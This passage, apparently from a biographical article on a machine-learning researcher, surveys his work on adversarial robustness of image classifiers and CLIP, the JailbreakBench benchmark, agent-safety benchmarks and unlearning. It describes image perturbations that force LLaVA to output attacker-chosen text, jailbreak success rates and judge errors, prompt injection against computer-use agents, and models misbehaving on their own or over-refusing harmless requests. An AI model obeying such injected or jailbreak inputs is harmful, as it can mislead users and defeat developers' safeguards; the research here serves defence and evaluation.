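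This flexibility also helped with unattacked images that differed from the training data, such as sketches or blurred photographs. Croce and colleagues mixed four vision transformers, one for each of the three norms and one fine-tuned on unaltered images. The four mixing weights add up to one, so only three need to be chosen. A few labelled examples of the new kind of image are enough to choose them, whereas retraining would adjust millions of parameters. The researchers tried 460 combinations on 1,000 labelled images from most of the datasets. In a separate experiment, about 100 images were enough to reliably find a good soup.

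Across ImageNet and seven variants of it, soups chosen separately for each dataset averaged 64.2% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for an ordinary network and 60.1% for AdvProp, the best competing method. This comparison favours the soups, because the other methods got no labelled examples from each variant. A single soup for all eight datasets reached 59.5%, slightly below AdvProp.

The largest gain was on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The soup classified 67.0% of these by shape, compared with 59.5% for an adversarially trained network and 30.5% for an ordinary one. The best soups gave the ordinary network a weight of −0.4, the lowest value allowed. Croce and colleagues thought this negative weight might counteract the network's reliance on texture. They chose the soup using all 1,280 of these images, so the 67.0% was not measured on new images, although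 choosing only three numbers leaves little room for overfitting.

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022), a second paper from the internship, mixed a much smaller part of the network: the classification token of a vision transformer, a learned vector that the network processes along with the image. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal trained one version of the token on unaltered images and another on adversarial examples, and shared all other parameters. The second token added 768 parameters to the model's 86 million. With the first token, accuracy on ImageNet was 83.6%, about one percentage point higher than after ordinary training. With the second, robust accuracy was 49.9% against l-infinity changes of up to 4/255, under PGD with 40 steps. Averaging the two tokens gave intermediate behaviour.

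### The thesis and its prizes

Croce finished his doctorate summa cum laude. His 213-page thesis, *Evaluating and improving the robustness of image classifiers against adversarial attacks* (2023), won two prizes the following year. One, according to his CV, was the Wilhelm Schickard Dissertation Award for the best dissertation in Tübingen's computer science department.

The other was the DAGM MVTec Dissertation Award, which DAGM, the German Association for Pattern Recognition, gives for an outstanding dissertation completed in the previous year. It comes with 2,500 euros from MVTec, a machine vision company. According to MVTec (2024), Croce received it on 11 September 2024 in Garching, near Munich. Carsten Steger, the company's research director, called AutoAttack the "de facto standard" for evaluating robustness and said RobustBench had accelerated research on defences.

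### Protecting models that combine images and text

Croce moved to EPFL in October 2023 but continued to work with Hein's group. He and Hein began studying CLIP with Christian Schlarmann and Naman Deep Singh, both at Tübingen. CLIP is a model that converts images and text into vectors called embeddings and places matching images and captions close together. Many vision-language models, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, pass CLIP's image embeddings to a language model. An attacker can therefore make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence, such as an instruction to visit a fraudulent website, by slightly changing an image.

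An earlier defence, TeCoA, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with adversarial training on the labelled classes of ImageNet. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) identified two problems with this in *Robust CLIP*. Training on a fixed set of classes can distort the embeddings of images outside those classes. TeCoA's objective also depends only on an embedding's direction, so the length can change freely, but LLaVA's language model uses both direction and length.

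Their method, FARE, needs no labels. For each image $x$, it minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\leq\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. PGD looks for the altered image $z$ whose new embedding is farthest from the original embedding of $x$, and training then pulls the two together. The unaltered image is itself one of the allowed choices of $z$, so a small loss also means that ordinary images keep nearly the same embedding. A developer can then replace the encoder in LLaVA without retraining the rest. The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the cost of training CLIP.

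In the table, the LLaVA score is an average over two captioning and two question-answering tasks and is not a percentage. Classification accuracy is an average over 13 datasets other than ImageNet. The fraction after each method's name is the largest change used in training.

| Image encoder | LLaVA, unaltered images | LLaVA, attacks up to 4/255 | Classification, unaltered images | Classification, attacks up to 4/255 |
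|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 61.1% | 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA was that it preserved more accuracy on unaltered images, but its losses were still large and uneven. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% with the original encoder to 18.3% with the more robust version of FARE.

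Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, using 25 images for each and 10,000 iterations of Auto-PGD. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder at both 2/255 and 4/255, while none succeeded against the more robust version of FARE. They also tested jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model give answers its developers trained it to refuse. With image changes of up to 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests using the original encoder and 15 using FARE. Without any attack, it complied with 12 and 13, respectively. They called this test preliminary and warned that it might overestimate robustness.

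Later researchers used FARE as a baseline. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits it with reducing TeCoA's overfitting. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained FARE for larger images and tested it against changes of up to 8/255, twice the limit used in its training. With FARE, LLaVA's average captioning score was 87.6 on unaltered images and 39.0 under a single run of Auto-PGD. It fell to 13.0 under a stronger sequence of attacks, compared with 1.1 for the original CLIP. Attempts to force a chosen caption, which had all failed at 4/255 in the original study, mostly succeeded at 8/255.

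An encoder adversarially trained on web-scale image and text data scored 41.6 under the stronger attacks. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower score to the requirement that its embeddings stay close to CLIP's. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the other encoder was also trained on far more data. They also had to train LLaVA around the other encoder, a step that FARE was designed to avoid.

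## Language models at EPFL and a research group at Aalto, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Croce joined Nicolas Flammarion's Theory of Machine Learning group at EPFL. He had already written several papers with Flammarion and with Maksym Andriushchenko, who had left Hein's group for a doctorate under Flammarion. Croce's CV of May 2025 lists ten papers with Andriushchenko. Five of them, including Square Attack and RobustBench, came out between 2019 and 2023. The other five come from Croce's time at EPFL and are all about language models.

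Language models are harder to evaluate than image classifiers. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but a language model writes free text, which has to be assessed for whether it is helpful, harmful or correct. Croce and his co-authors mostly used another language model as the judge, so they also had to find out how reliable its judgments were.

### Choosing training examples by length

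A language model fresh from pre-training follows instructions poorly. Developers usually fix this with instruction fine-tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses. By 2023 there were two well-known ways to pick a small set of pairs. LIMA used 1,000 pairs collected by hand. AlpaGasus used GPT-3.5-Turbo to grade the 52,000 pairs in a collection called Alpaca, and kept those that scored at least 4.5 out of 5.

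In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that takes much less computation, which was to keep the 1,000 pairs with the longest responses. Croce supervised Hao Zhao, who was a master's student. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on each set and asked GPT-4 which model's answers were better. The model trained on the longest Alpaca responses won 46.3% of its comparisons with the LIMA model and lost 28.3%. GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of those long responses only 3.5 points, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them.

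The new model's wins are unlikely to be due to length bias, the tendency of language models used as judges to prefer long answers. The LIMA model's answers were about as long, and it still lost. GPT-4 still preferred the new model when the researchers forced the models trained on Alpaca and AlpaGasus to write more. Human judges, told to ignore length, preferred the new model in 71.0% of 425 comparisons with a model trained on all of Alpaca.

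With the larger Llama-2-13B, however, the rule did not beat LIMA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo, the rule raised Llama-2-7B's win rate only from 2.74% to 3.16%. Having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the 1,000 responses brought the win rate to 6.00%. "Alignment" in the title means following instructions, and Zhao and colleagues state that they did not look at safety.

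In a follow-up at ICLR 2025, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model needs fine-tuning at all. They studied URIAL, an earlier method that puts three example questions and answers into the prompt of a model that has not been fine-tuned, and found that much of its success came from the settings for sampling words. With those settings, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 out of 10 on a standard test without examples and 7.00 with them.

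They then compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same high-quality examples. The two did about equally well on the first question of a conversation. On the second question, fine-tuning was clearly better, and prompting did worse than using no examples. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the prompted models were copying the style of the examples too closely.

### A benchmark for jailbreaks

Researchers studying jailbreaks had tested different harmful requests and measured the resources an attack required in different ways, and many kept their prompts secret. This made their results hard to compare. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) presented a common test, *JailbreakBench*, at NeurIPS 2024. Five of the twelve authors, including Croce, had worked on RobustBench.

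The definition of success shows what had changed since then. A prompt $P$ is a jailbreak for a harmful goal $G$ if

$$\mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\,G)=\text{True}$$

The prompt can be any text of any length, so it has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel value. The result also depends on the judge.

To choose an automated judge, Chao and colleagues collected 200 jailbreak prompts with the models' answers. Three experts labelled them, agreeing about 95% of the time, and the majority vote set each label. The researchers added 100 harmless examples that look like harmful ones, and compared the verdicts of six automated judges with these labels.

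| Judge | Agreement with the labels | Harmless answers flagged as harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that match fixed phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

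Phrase matching, which some earlier studies had used, was barely better than chance. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were about equally good judges. The team chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can download it, whereas OpenAI can change GPT-4 at any time. They also barred attacks and defences from using the judge, since a method could otherwise exploit its mistakes.

The benchmark also fixes the set of requests, with 100 harmful ones in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 55 are new and the rest come from older collections. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one harmful request is to plan a fake charity, and its counterpart is about businesses that have illegally misused donations. The counterparts expose models that seem safe because they refuse nearly everything. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, another open model,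 refused 9%. The benchmark also standardises the instructions each model receives in advance, the length of its answers, and the sampling, which always picks the most likely next word.

JailbreakBench's leaderboard code came from RobustBench, but its rules are looser than RobustBench's. It accepts any attack and any defence, and attackers are asked to submit their prompts so that others can check them. Chao and colleagues did not prescribe an attack because they expected the best one to vary with the defence, as Croce had found with test-time defences for images.

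Their first results support that choice. On Llama-2, three of the four attacks succeeded on at most 3% of the harmful requests, and the fourth succeeded on 90%. With only the first three, the model would have seemed very robust. The first results for defences are weaker evidence, because the researchers reused prompts written for the undefended models. They point out that this gives only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

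Publishing working jailbreaks could help people misuse models. Chao and colleagues argued that most of the attack code was already public, that search engines could supply most of the information sought in the prompts, and that developers could train their models on the collection. They showed their results to leading AI companies before release. Google's Gemini team was an early user of the benchmark's requests.

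JailbreakBench did not settle how to run such tests. In October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, still described the problem of telling whether results differ because of the models or because of the evaluation methods.

### From chatbots to agents

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion published a study of jailbreaks at ICLR 2025. According to EPFL's *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* (2024), the study found that even the latest safety-trained models remained vulnerable to them. In 2024 Croce won a competition on detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a language model during training.

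Croce and Andriushchenko then turned to agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Their benchmark OS-Harm, which NeurIPS accepted in September 2025, covers three kinds of harm, according to the later benchmark *OSGuard* (2026): the user asks for something harmful, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection), or the model misbehaves on its own. *OSGuard* criticises benchmarks of this kind because many of their tasks make the harmful goal or the hostile setting explicit. It concentrates on ordinary tasks where the danger lies in how the agent carries them out, which OS-Harm's third category partly covers.

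By then both men were setting up their own groups. Andriushchenko joined the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in September 2025 and leads its AI Safety and Alignment group, which is particularly interested in autonomous agents, according to the institute's *AI Safety and Alignment*. In January 2026 the institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026) announced a $1,000,000 grant for this research. According to EPFL, he is also a chapter lead for the new edition of the International AI Safety Report.

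### Making a model forget

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) studies how to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or dangerous information, from a trained language model. Retraining without the unwanted text is too expensive, so "unlearning" methods alter the finished model. Croce is the fourth of the five authors and Hein the last. The first author, Naman Deep Singh, had been one of Croce's master's students.

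Most unlearning methods use a forget set, containing what the model should lose, and a retain set of other material that it should keep. They minimise

$$\lambda_F L_F+\lambda_R L_R$$

where $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the losses on the two sets and the $\lambda$s set their relative importance. The simplest forget loss rewards the model for making the correct answer less likely. This loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it until the model produces nonsense.

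JensUn, the new method, trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set. On the retain set, it trains the model to give each possible next word the same probability as before. Both losses use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

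Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the more common Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which can grow without limit. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$.

The main difference appears at the start of training. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal. The absolute values of the gradient with respect to the logits add up to

$$2(1-q)\ \text{ for KL},\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\ \text{ for Jensen-Shannon}$$

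A model that can answer a question is very unlikely to begin with "No idea". If $q$ is 0.001, the KL gradient is 1.998, almost its maximum, while the Jensen-Shannon gradient is about 0.007. Both gradients include a factor of $q$, because a small change to the logit of a very unlikely word hardly alters its probability. The KL loss has a slope of $1/q$ near zero, which cancels this factor. The slope of the Jensen-Shannon loss grows only logarithmically, so its gradient still shrinks towards zero. This gradient rises once the model starts to learn the refusal, reaching about 0.22 at $q=0.1$.

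At first, the retain gradient is zero with either loss because the model is still identical to the original. The first updates with KL therefore push the model hard towards refusing while nothing protects its other abilities. With Jensen-Shannon, both gradients start near zero and stay roughly balanced. In the experiments, the quality of the KL model's answers dropped early and never recovered.

Singh and colleagues also made the test of forgetting stricter. Many earlier studies asked each question once and measured how many words the answer shared with the correct one, so a correct answer in different words could count as forgotten. The new test asks each question in 15 wordings, using each wording once alone and once after three questions from the retain set with their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each answer is correct. A fact counts as forgotten only if all 30 answers are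 wrong, which is the same worst-case evaluation that AutoAttack applies to images.

The stricter test raised measured recall by 31% over asking once for the original Llama-3.2-3B model, and by up to 43% after unlearning. Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, because a model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would almost certainly be right at least once in 30 tries. The researchers therefore wrote 100 forget questions and 500 retain questions whose answers are specific names, dates or places. The questions cover five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars.

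The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B after 200 steps of unlearning. The win rate compares the unlearned model's general answers with the original model's, and 0.50 means they are equally good. For the last column, the researchers trained the model again on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten facts.

| Method | Recall of facts to forget | Accuracy on related facts | Win rate | Recall after further training |
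|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 0.50 | – |
| GradDiff: makes correct answers less likely | 2.0% | 46.8% | 0.22 | 53.0% |
| RMU: alters internal representations | 12.0% | 59.1% | 0.37 | 24.0% |
| Refusal with KL divergence | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0.36 | 51.0% |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.48 | 23.0% |

JensUn had the best combination of forgetting and answer quality. But the last column does not support the paper's subtitle, which describes the forgetting as "almost irreversible", because JensUn was hardly better than RMU after 200 steps. The claim depends on longer training. With 400 steps, JensUn's recall after the same further training was only 3%, compared with 23% for RMU. In a harder test, the researchers retrained a JensUn model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics. Recall on the other three was 5% after 200 steps of retraining and 15% after 1,000.

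JensUn also harmed related knowledge more on a second benchmark, which covers famous people. When it was used to remove knowledge of ten of them from the small model Phi-3 Mini, recall on direct questions fell from 78.6% to 6.1%, but accuracy on related facts also fell, from 60.8% to 42.4%. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and the tests used single questions rather than conversations. As with attacks on image classifiers, one correct answer proves that the model still has the knowledge, but it may still have it even after 30 wrong answers.

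### A group in Finland

Croce holds a tenure-track position at Aalto. Aalto University announced him as one of nine new professors joining ELLIS Institute Finland as principal investigators in the 2025–2026 academic year. The institute is part of ELLIS, a European network for machine learning research. Croce told the Tübingen AI Center that he was learning to supervise students and trying to recreate the atmosphere he had enjoyed in Tübingen.

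In an October 2025 Aalto University interview, *The research puzzle of when humans and AI don't see eye to eye*, Croce said he wants to recruit doctoral students and postdocs to work on the robustness of models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. He also wants to extend his work on benchmarks to generative AI. He is also interested in whether such multimodal models perceive things as people do, and his homepage lists visual and semantic similarity as examples. He began this work at EPFL with UniSim, a benchmark and set of models for measuring similarity across images and text.

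His CV lists two grants he co-wrote. Google gave $100,000 in 2024 for work on robust content moderation models, and Schmidt Sciences gave $200,000 in 2025 for "Robust LLM-based Scoring of Agent Alignment". The latter title suggests that he is returning to the problem of finding a trustworthy judge, this time for agents.

In the Aalto interview, Croce said that features that matter a lot to people may not matter to models, and vice versa. He called the reasons for this a mystery and described models' odd ways of solving tasks as "a safety and a legal concern". He did not say which laws or harms he meant. A general news search found no other statements by him on AI risk or regulation, though he may have made some elsewhere.
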